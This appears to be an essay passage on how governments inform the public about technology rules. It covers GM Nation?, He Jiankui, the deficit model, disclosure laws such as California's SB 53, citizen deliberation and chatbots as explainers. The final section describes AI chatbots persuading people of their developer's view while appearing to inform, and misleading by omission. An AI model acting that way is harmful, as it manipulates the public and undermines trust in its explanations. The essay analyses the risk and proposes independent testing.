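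The House of Commons approved the technique in February 2015 by 382 votes to 128. The law kept a fairly clear line by letting doctors replace faulty mitochondria but still barring them from altering the nuclear DNA of an embryo they planned to implant. Critics argued that Parliament had nevertheless crossed the more important line by allowing a genetic change that children could inherit. The consultation had at least put that objection in front of legislators before they voted. In 2025 the Newcastle team reported that eight babies had been born after the treatment.

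### "GM Nation?"

In the summer of 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate, called "GM Nation?", on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. The debate lasted about six weeks and cost roughly £500,000. It began with a few large regional meetings, and local councils and community groups then organised hundreds of their own. Anyone could attend or fill in a questionnaire.

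The organisers knew that activists might dominate an open debate, so they also recruited 77 people who had not been involved in the issue. They divided them into ten groups, each of which met twice. In the two weeks between meetings, the participants looked into the subject for themselves and kept diaries. Separately, researchers led by Nick Pidgeon surveyed a representative sample after the debate.

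| | Who took part? | What did they think? |
|---|---|---|
| Open debate | Anyone who chose to; about 37,000 questionnaires | 54% never wanted GM crops grown in Britain |
| Recruited groups | 77 people with no previous involvement | Less hostile and less certain at first, more doubtful after two weeks |
| Survey after the debate | About 1,360 people, representative of the public | 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it, and most of the rest were undecided or had mixed views |

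The open debate and the survey asked different questions, so the gap between 54% and 36% only roughly measures how unrepresentative the open debate was. But a government that looked only at the questionnaires would have missed the large number of people in the middle. Most people in the survey had never heard of the debate.

The official report concluded that the more people engaged with GM issues, the harder their attitudes became. The open debate can't prove this, because people who already disliked GM crops had more reason to turn up. The recruited groups are better evidence, since the organisers asked the same people for their views before and after they took part. These participants became more willing to accept some benefits, such as those in medicine and for poorer countries, but they also grew more worried about health, the environment and the motives of companies. However, there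 were only 77 of them, so the margin of error on any percentage is about 11 points, and there was no comparison group. Larger studies have tested the link between knowledge of GM food and attitudes to it more thoroughly.

If the finding is right, scientists who expected information to produce support were wrong. The participants had not necessarily misunderstood, because nobody could tell them much about effects over several decades, and a person who learns how little experts know about a risk may sensibly become more careful.

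Many participants in the debate suspected the government had already made up its mind. In March 2004 ministers rejected a blanket ban and approved one type of GM maize under strict conditions, and its manufacturer soon withdrew it. Participants could not have known whether the debate had changed anything, because other evidence also influenced the decision, including large farm trials which found that growing some GM crops left less food for wildlife.

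### Experts who did not know the rules

The Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop or stockpile biological weapons, took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). Shortly after Asilomar, Baltimore said at another meeting that an international treaty on biological warfare would be a good idea. Cobb reports that an American arms control official then telephoned to tell him that one already existed and covered new weapons. Baltimore had publicly called biological warfare a serious issue, and he won a Nobel Prize that same year, but he had not known what the treaty covered.

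Thirty years later this was still common. From the mid-2000s, Malcolm Dando of the University of Bradford and Brian Rappert of the University of Exeter led seminars at British universities, and then in more than a dozen other countries, on the misuse of research. They asked biologists questions such as whether there were experiments that nobody should do or results that nobody should publish. Few participants knew much about the convention, and few had considered that their own work might help someone make a weapon. The seminars were discussions rather than tests, so they don't give a reliable percentage. But most were part of a department's regular seminar series, so the audiences were not limited to people who already cared about weapons.

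The convention had been public all along, but a biologist could have a successful career without reading it because no employer or journal asked her about it. Better awareness would not have stopped governments from cheating. The Soviet Union had signed the convention and secretly used recombinant DNA to develop weapons, in a programme that began before Asilomar.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos whose DNA he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He cited a 2017 report by the US National Academies and presented his experiment as consistent with it. The report had said that trials of such editing might be permissible one day if they met strict conditions. Among other things, the editing had to prevent a serious disease and there had to be no reasonable alternative. Most scientists thought the experiment clearly failed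 these conditions, because doctors already had a safe way to keep a father's HIV from infecting his child.

Many people had understood the scientific community's position as an outright ban. *Trust in Science*, published before the twins were born, refers in its subtitle to "the Ban on Human Germline Editing". Germline editing makes changes that children can inherit. A scientist who thinks he has met a list of conditions may read it as permission, even if others read it as a ban because they think nobody can meet the conditions yet. After the announcement, the heads of the American and Chinese academies called for more specific standards.

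Vague criteria are only part of the explanation. Chinese rules from 2003 already forbade doctors to use genetically altered embryos to start a pregnancy. In 2019, a Chinese court found that He Jiankui's team had forged ethical approval documents and sentenced him to three years in prison. Several American scientists knew about his plans, and some advised him against them, but none spoke out publicly. They understood the norm well enough to recognise a breach, but they had no obvious authority to report it to.

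### What the more successful cases have in common

The Cambridge board, the 14-day rule and the decision on mitochondrial donation each gave people a fairly clear line to discuss. Cambridge banned research that required more than a certain level of containment, Warnock's committee limited embryo research to 14 days, and the law on mitochondrial donation allowed no changes to nuclear DNA. "GM Nation?" had no such line, because the government wanted to judge each crop separately. The criteria that He Jiankui cited were also less clear, because they depended on words like "serious" and "reasonable".

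People also had time to learn. The Cambridge board studied for four months, and Parliament argued about embryos for six years after Warnock's report. The recruited groups in "GM Nation?" had two weeks.

The participants could also see which decision they might influence. Cambridge board members knew that the City Council was waiting for their report before deciding whether Harvard could proceed. That gave them a reason to attend 35 meetings and scientists on both sides a reason to explain themselves clearly. The public had less direct influence on the two British laws, but people could write to a member of Parliament who was about to vote.

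Scientists and officials may remember these three cases as successes partly because each ended with the research being permitted. The people in "GM Nation?" who became more doubtful may have learned just as much. A fairer standard is whether participants could explain the rule and give reasons for their view of it, but none of these exercises tested that properly.

Cambridge could let its residents make a real decision because a laboratory needs local permits and the city had legal powers over public health. Americans who voted on data centres in 2026 had similar power over a building in their own town, but they have none over the safety framework of the company that will train its models there.

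## Which ways of informing the public work?

The residents on the Cambridge review board learned enough biology to write rules for it, but they had four months and 35 meetings. A government that wants millions of people to understand its AI rules needs a method that takes less of each person's time. Many officials and scientists assume that publishing the facts is enough. Researchers call this the deficit model, the idea that people resist a technology because they lack knowledge and would come closer to the experts' view if somebody taught them the science.

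People on both sides of the AI debate can assume that a better-informed public will agree with them. A developer may expect people who understand AI to fear it less and want fewer rules, while a campaigner may expect people who understand the risks to want more rules.

### Do people who know more approve more?

*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) tested the deficit model with 193 national surveys conducted in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. Respondents answered factual questions, such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves, and gave their opinions on science in general or on particular technologies. Among people of the same age, gender and education, those whose knowledge was one standard deviation higher had attitudes only 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. If both scores follow a bell curve, a person who knew more than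 84% of the public would be more favourable than about 53% of it, compared with 50% for a person of average knowledge.

The link between general knowledge and attitudes to science as a whole was somewhat stronger, at 0.14. It was about zero for GM food and slightly negative for environmental science. One environmental question was whether science would solve environmental problems "with little change to our way of life". People who know more science may have good reason to doubt that, so a less favourable answer is not necessarily less informed.

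*Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that people who knew more about science tended to view it more favourably in all but one of 144 countries. This gives the deficit model some support, but the correlation in the older surveys was too small for a government to expect much from teaching facts. The correlation also doesn't show that knowledge causes approval, because people who already like science may read more about it.

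People can also be wrong about how much they know, as a study of attitudes to GM food shows. In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019) asked 501 American adults how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they understood it, then gave them 15 true-or-false questions on science. The strongest opponents had the lowest scores but rated their understanding highest. This fits the deficit model better than the results of Allum and colleagues do, perhaps because Fernbach and colleagues focused on how extreme people's opposition was. But it also suggests that the people who most need an explanation may be the least likely to look for one. For example, someone who is certain that no law applies to AI companies has no reason to search for California's SB 53.

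Greater knowledge can go with deeper disagreement about climate change. For *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (2012), Kahan, Peters and colleagues asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, and tested their scientific knowledge and ability to reason with numbers. Under the deficit model, people with higher scores should have been more worried. They were slightly less worried, with correlations of −0.05 for scientific knowledge and −0.09 for numerical ability.

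The averages hid a division between people with different values. Those who favoured equality and collective action rated the risk of climate change at 7.4 on average, while those who favoured social hierarchy and individual freedom rated it at 3.15. People with higher scores were a little more worried in the first group and less worried in the second, so the gap was widest among the people best able to understand the evidence. Opinions on nuclear power followed the same pattern.

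Kahan and colleagues suggest that this may be sensible for an individual. An oil refinery worker's beliefs have almost no effect on the climate, but he could lose friends by worrying about it openly. If he is good with numbers, he is also better at finding reasons to dismiss unwelcome evidence. The survey measured people only once, so it can't show that learning science made them disagree more. The researchers wanted experiments to test their explanation.

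Americans are not yet divided over AI in this way, since majorities of both Democrats and Republicans want more regulation. It may be easier to explain the rules now than after a few more elections in which rival super PACs spend millions on the issue.

Values already affect opinions on AI, though. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 students who had just completed a graduate course in AI. Individualism, egalitarianism, risk aversion and scepticism about technology all helped explain attitudes. The students were more supportive than the public of using AI, but no more supportive of regulating it. This is a problem for campaigners who expect technical knowledge to create demand for rules, but people who choose to study AI probably liked it beforehand, so the course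 may not have caused the difference.

### Can an explanation change people's minds?

Experiments have had more hopeful results than surveys. *Climate Change Conceptual Change* (Michael Ranney and Dav Clark, 2016) reports seven experiments on how people learn about global warming. The first five showed that almost no Americans knew the basic mechanism: sunlight warms the ground, the ground gives off infrared radiation, and greenhouse gases absorb some of it, which slows the loss of heat to space.

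Ranney and Clark then taught people the mechanism in sessions of 2 to 45 minutes. The participants understood it better, and the improvement lasted. Both liberals and conservatives also became more likely to accept that climate change is real. Seven well-chosen statistics had a similar effect on acceptance. In the last experiment, however, misleading statistics reduced acceptance and made people much less confident in what they knew.

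These findings are compatible with the survey by Kahan and colleagues, because general knowledge of science differs from an explanation of the point in dispute. Someone can know that electrons are smaller than atoms without knowing why carbon dioxide warms the planet. The experiments also showed people the explanation directly, whereas outside the laboratory many would never read it and others would soon hear a politician attack it.

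Explaining a rule differs from explaining the climate, because a person can understand a rule perfectly and still oppose it. Suppose 100 people read a short guide to SB 53, and the number who know that the law sets no safety standard for models rises from 20 to 80. Fifteen people who had supported the law might now oppose it as too weak, while fifteen who had opposed it might now support it because it doesn't ban anything. The number of supporters would stay the same, so a government that measured only approval would conclude that the guide had failed, even though most readers had learned something important.

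Experiments on AI have often measured concern rather than knowledge of the rules. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments with 10,800 participants, some of whom read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms such as bias. This counters the common objection that warnings about extreme risks distract people from existing problems. It doesn't show that the readers knew any rules about either kind of risk.

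A researcher could test an explanation of SB 53 cheaply. One group would read the statute's own summary, a second a plain guide, and a third something unrelated. All three would then answer factual questions about the law and separately say whether they supported it. If the guide doubled the share of correct answers from 20% to 40%, about 80 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The researcher should also question everyone again a month later to see how much they remember.

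### Four ways to reach people

A good explanation still has to reach people. Governments and campaigners have relied on four main methods, which differ greatly in reach and cost.

| Method | Whom does it reach? | What does it cost? | What have researchers measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory disclosure | Anyone who looks, often only specialists | Little for the government, sometimes a lot for companies | Better behaviour by some organisations; many readers ignore the documents |
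| Metaphor and visible action | Most of a country, if the idea catches on | Little, but nobody can guarantee success | High awareness and changes in buying habits, with mixed understanding |
| Intermediaries, such as journalists and auditors | Their readers, members and clients | The salaries of a few specialists | More public discussion after news stories |
| Public deliberation | From a dozen to a few thousand people | A lot for each participant | Large changes in some participants' opinions |

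### Disclosure that people use

SB 53 relies mainly on mandatory disclosure. In *From Food to Finance*, Fung, Graham and colleagues (2005) studied 15 American disclosure systems and found that some worked very well, some moderately and some not at all. When a system succeeds, people learn something new and change what they buy or whom they vote for, and the organisation then improves to win them back. For this to happen, the information has to become part of decisions that the public and the organisation already make.

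Their simplest example is restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles County. Since the late 1990s, restaurants there have had to display a grade of A, B or C in the front window, based on an inspector's 100-point checklist. Customers see the grade while deciding where to eat and can compare it with the grade next door. Fung and colleagues reported that hygiene improved and that far fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning.

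The claim about hospitals has not held up well. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the data and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began. Illness then also fell in neighbouring counties, which had not changed their grading. The Los Angeles grades are still a good example of information that people can easily use, but the evidence that using it made them healthier is now much weaker.

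People may also use information for a purpose the government didn't intend. Officials wanted nutrition labels to reduce heart disease and cancer, but many shoppers wanted to lose weight, so they counted calories and paid less attention to saturated fat. American states published the addresses of convicted sex offenders so that neighbours could be careful, but some neighbours attacked the offenders.

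Fung, Graham and Weil's *Full Disclosure* (2007) lists five features that a disclosure policy of this kind needs: a specific purpose, named disclosers, a defined scope, a standard structure for the information, and enforcement. SB 53 has all of these except a standard structure. Each developer writes its framework in its own format, which makes the frameworks hard to compare.

A standard format can mislead people too. American factories have to report how many pounds of each toxic chemical they release, but not how dangerous the release is. A pound of one chemical may do far more harm than a pound of another. Some factories also reported sudden drops in pollution after changing only how they estimated it. If a regulator made AI developers publish the number of safety tests they had run, a company could similarly raise its number by running a hundred easy tests.

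The strongest critics of mandatory disclosure are two law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. In *The Failure of Mandated Discourse* (2011), they argued that it fails to inform people and often harms those it is meant to help. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), they explained that disclosures describe complicated facts in complicated language, which the people who need protection are least able to follow. Simplifying one document helps little, they argued, because people receive so many.

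American mortgages are their best example. A federal agency designed a clearer form for borrowers, and it did well in experiments. But a borrower taking out a real loan receives at least 50 forms, sometimes over a hundred pages, and the clearer form is only one of them. Each legislator who requires another form takes up a little more of people's attention, and none is responsible for the total.

The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach, because mandatory disclosure often seems to work. Their argument is most persuasive when a law expects ordinary people to read long documents before making a choice. Few people will read OpenAI's framework before asking ChatGPT for a recipe, and if they had to click through a warning, they would soon ignore it as they ignore others. But a disclosure can change an organisation even when hardly any ordinary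 people read it. Few investors study company accounts, but analysts and fund managers do, and their reactions quickly affect the share price.

### The ozone hole and the spray can

In the 1970s many people acted on a technical danger without reading any disclosures. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans, could break down in the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Americans bought fewer sprays, and some manufacturers dropped CFCs before the US banned most such products in 1978. British scientists reported severe thinning of the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol two years later.

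The sociologist Sheldon Ungar asked in a 2000 article why the public knew something about this threat but much less about climate change. He argued that popular culture had already supplied the metaphors. People who had seen spaceships with protective shields could easily picture a shield around the Earth, rays getting through it and a hole that let in more. The danger also seemed immediate, because everyone knew about sunburn and could connect it with skin cancer. Climate change had no equally simple picture at the time.

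The metaphor of an ozone "hole" cannot have started the boycott of spray cans, because Americans had turned against them about a decade before scientists discovered the hole. The earlier image of an ozone layer or shield may have helped. It also helped that people could easily give up sprays, since a roll-on deodorant cost no more and worked just as well. Manufacturers had substitutes for CFCs in many products, which made it easier for governments to agree on limits.

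Although awareness was widespread, many Americans mistakenly came to believe that the ozone hole was a main cause of global warming. Some thought they could help stop the warming by avoiding spray cans, long after the US had banned CFCs in most of them. The metaphor was accurate enough to support a ban on CFCs, but it misled people about global warming.

Shoppers in 1975 could read the contents on a spray can's label and choose another product, but a person who uses a chatbot can't tell whether its developer skipped a safety test. A government could require a mark on models that an independent auditor had checked against the developer's safety framework, so that customers could avoid unmarked models. But the mark might also persuade people that a model was safe when the auditor had confirmed only that the developer had kept weak promises.

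### People who read the rules for everyone else

Journalists, auditors and campaign groups can turn a long document into something the public can use. *Full Disclosure* describes these intermediaries as pivotal in making company accounts, mortgage data and reports of toxic pollution effective. American banks, for example, must publish data on their mortgage lending by race, sex, income and neighbourhood. Few borrowers would study these figures before choosing a bank, but community groups could use them to show that a bank was neglecting a neighbourhood.

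Ben-Shahar and Schneider also like intermediaries, but think they can replace mandatory disclosure and work without it. That is plausible for a magazine that buys ten washing machines and tests them, but less so for frontier AI, because nobody can buy a record of what a company tested inside its own laboratory. Zhu could find the weakened promises that companies left out of their summaries only because the companies had published each version of their frameworks.

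A few news outlets can increase public discussion of a policy subject. In a randomised experiment published in *Science* in 2017, Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets. Small groups of these outlets agreed to publish stories on a chosen policy subject in weeks that the researchers picked at random. Over the following week, Americans wrote more Twitter posts about that subject, an increase equal to about 63% of a normal day's posts on it. The researchers measured discussion rather than understanding, though public discussion can also help to create common knowledge.

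Intermediaries cost little per person reached. If a specialist costs $150,000 a year and explains the rules to a million people, that is 15 cents per person. But whoever pays her may influence what she writes. Auditors under the White House accord work for the companies they assess, and many campaign groups depend on donors with strong views on AI. *Full Disclosure* notes that legislators often cannot control whether such groups form. A government could pay for several independent groups, as some countries do with consumer organisations, and let them criticise each other's work.

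### Asking a small group to study the question

In public deliberation, a selected group of people receives balanced briefings, questions experts and then forms a judgement. The measured shifts in opinion can be very large. In 2019 James Fishkin, Alice Siu and colleagues held "America in One Room", a long weekend of discussion among 523 American voters in Texas. Among the Republicans taking part, the share who thought that undocumented immigrants should have to return home before applying to enter legally fell from 79% to 40%.

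Several organisations have tried deliberation on AI:

- **Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta** brought together 1,545 people online from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US in October 2023. They discussed how chatbots should give advice and how human they should seem. Majorities accepted chatbots that remember earlier conversations or behave like people, provided that users know about it.
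- **The People's Panel on AI** gave 11 members of the British public access to experts and events around the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Their recommendations included a global body to govern AI.
- **A Belgian citizens' panel** of 60 randomly selected people spent three weekends in early 2024 discussing what role AI should have in the EU.
- **The Collective Intelligence Project**, a non-profit, runs Global Dialogues, in which about 1,000 people at a time from dozens of countries answer questions about AI online and react to each other's answers.

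These exercises produced different kinds of evidence. Stanford surveyed its participants before and after the discussion, so it could measure changes in opinion. The British and Belgian panels produced recommendations, but groups of 11 and 60 are too small to give reliable national percentages. The Global Dialogues reach many more countries, but their participants don't spend days with experts, so the results are closer to a detailed opinion poll than to an informed judgement.

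The four exercises asked what people want from AI, which legislators need to know. None set out to teach people what a particular law or company framework requires, so a participant could have a thoughtful opinion on whether chatbots should seem human without knowing what California makes developers publish.

Deliberation is also too expensive to offer to everyone. If each participant cost only $500, including payment for their time, a programme for 250 million American adults would cost $125 billion. People who don't take part learn little unless somebody tells them what the participants concluded, and most Britons never heard of "GM Nation?".

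Oregon found a cheap way to share a citizen panel's conclusions with other voters. From 2010, panels of about two dozen voters each spent several days studying a proposal due for a statewide vote. Each panel wrote a one-page statement of its main findings and the best arguments on each side, which the state printed in the pamphlet it sends to every household with a voter. In experiments, people who read such statements knew more about the proposals, including facts that were inconvenient for their own side. A state could ask a similar panel to write one page on an AI law, although the panel would be describing a rule that changes more often than a ballot proposal.

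### Chatbots as explainers

A chatbot could patiently explain an AI rule to almost anyone at very little cost. A reader confused by "10^26 operations" could ask in her own language for an example, then ask whether the law covers a model she uses. Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots. The deficit model fails partly because general facts don't address a person's particular doubts, and a chatbot can respond to each of them.

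There is some evidence that responding to people's own reasons for a false belief can weaken that belief. In a study published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4, which answered the specific evidence each person gave. Participants' belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

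The same ability could make chatbots dangerous teachers. In June 2026 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A system this persuasive could persuade someone of its developer's view of a law while she thought she was only learning what the law required.

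A 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that readers might not notice when an AI model's explanation is persuading them. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models were most persuasive when they packed their answers with factual claims, which readers also expect from a good explanation. But the techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

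AI developers have a conflict of interest, because their chatbots would be explaining rules that apply to the developers themselves. A chatbot could mislead people without saying anything false, by describing its developer's safeguards at length and mentioning only briefly that the developer can change them. A chatbot's information can also simply be out of date, for instance if it describes Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause as if it still held.

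Independent testers could reduce these risks by regularly asking every major chatbot the same questions about SB 53 and the companies' frameworks, then publishing the mistakes and omissions. Developers could also make their chatbots show the relevant passage and its date so users could check the answer.

Even an accurate chatbot explains the rule to one person at a time. Like the villagers in Oaxaca who heard the soap opera at home, its users would not know who else had received the message.
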